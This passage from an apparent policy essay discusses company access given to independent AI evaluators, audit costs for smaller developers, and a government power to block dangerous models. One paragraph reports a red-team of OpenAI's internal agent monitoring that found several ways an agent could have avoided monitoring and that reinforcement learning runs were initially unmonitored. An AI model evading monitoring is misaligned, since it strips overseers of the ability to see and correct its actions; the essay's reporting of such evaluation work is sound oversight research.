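Some evaluators now get much more access than they would need to test a finished model. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of the nonprofit METR access similar to its own employees', according to *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

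Earlier work at OpenAI suggests that this kind of access is useful. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reports several ways an agent could have avoided monitoring. It also reports that when the tests began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. Outsiders who saw only the finished model could hardly have found that gap. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models, but nobody has measured whether this change prevented any harm.

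But the companies choose these evaluators and set the terms. An evaluator that publishes a damaging report may worry about losing access, much as Gujarat's auditors worried about losing clients. METR also works with both companies, so it could miss the same problems at two of the leading developers. A law could protect evaluators' access by letting the state, not the developer, decide when an evaluator has to leave.

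### Cost and government control

Compulsory audits cost smaller developers more relative to their revenue. A hypothetical $5 million audit would cost 1% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, but 0.05% for one with $10 billion. Revenue thresholds protect start-ups from this cost, but they also exempt a small company that trains a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act's spending threshold doesn't solve this, because the audit applies only to developers that exceed both the spending and revenue thresholds.

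A power to block models is more worrying, because officials could use it to favor some companies or punish others. The White House has kept its framework for evaluating models private, and critics quoted by Nolan warn that this secrecy may let Washington quietly decide who gets a head start. Some test details should stay secret because they could help someone build a weapon. But the government could publish the criteria for blocking a model without publishing the test questions, and a court could review the secret evidence in private.

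Officials will also make honest mistakes. Suppose developers release 20 advanced models a year, one of them dangerous, and the government blocks half of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. On average, it would block one dangerous model every two years and about one safe model a year. The policy would be worthwhile if a dangerous release did more than about twice as much damage as a wrongful block. If only one release in 200 were dangerous, it would have to do more than about 20 times as much damage as a wrongful block.

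A catastrophe that killed thousands of people would easily meet either condition, so there is a good case for giving governments some power to block models. The case is weaker for blocking a model over ordinary faults that the company could fix after release. Requiring a court order before any block would protect developers from abuse of this power, but getting the order could take too long if a model was already helping someone prepare an attack. A better rule would let officials impose a short suspension immediately and require a judge's approval to extend it.
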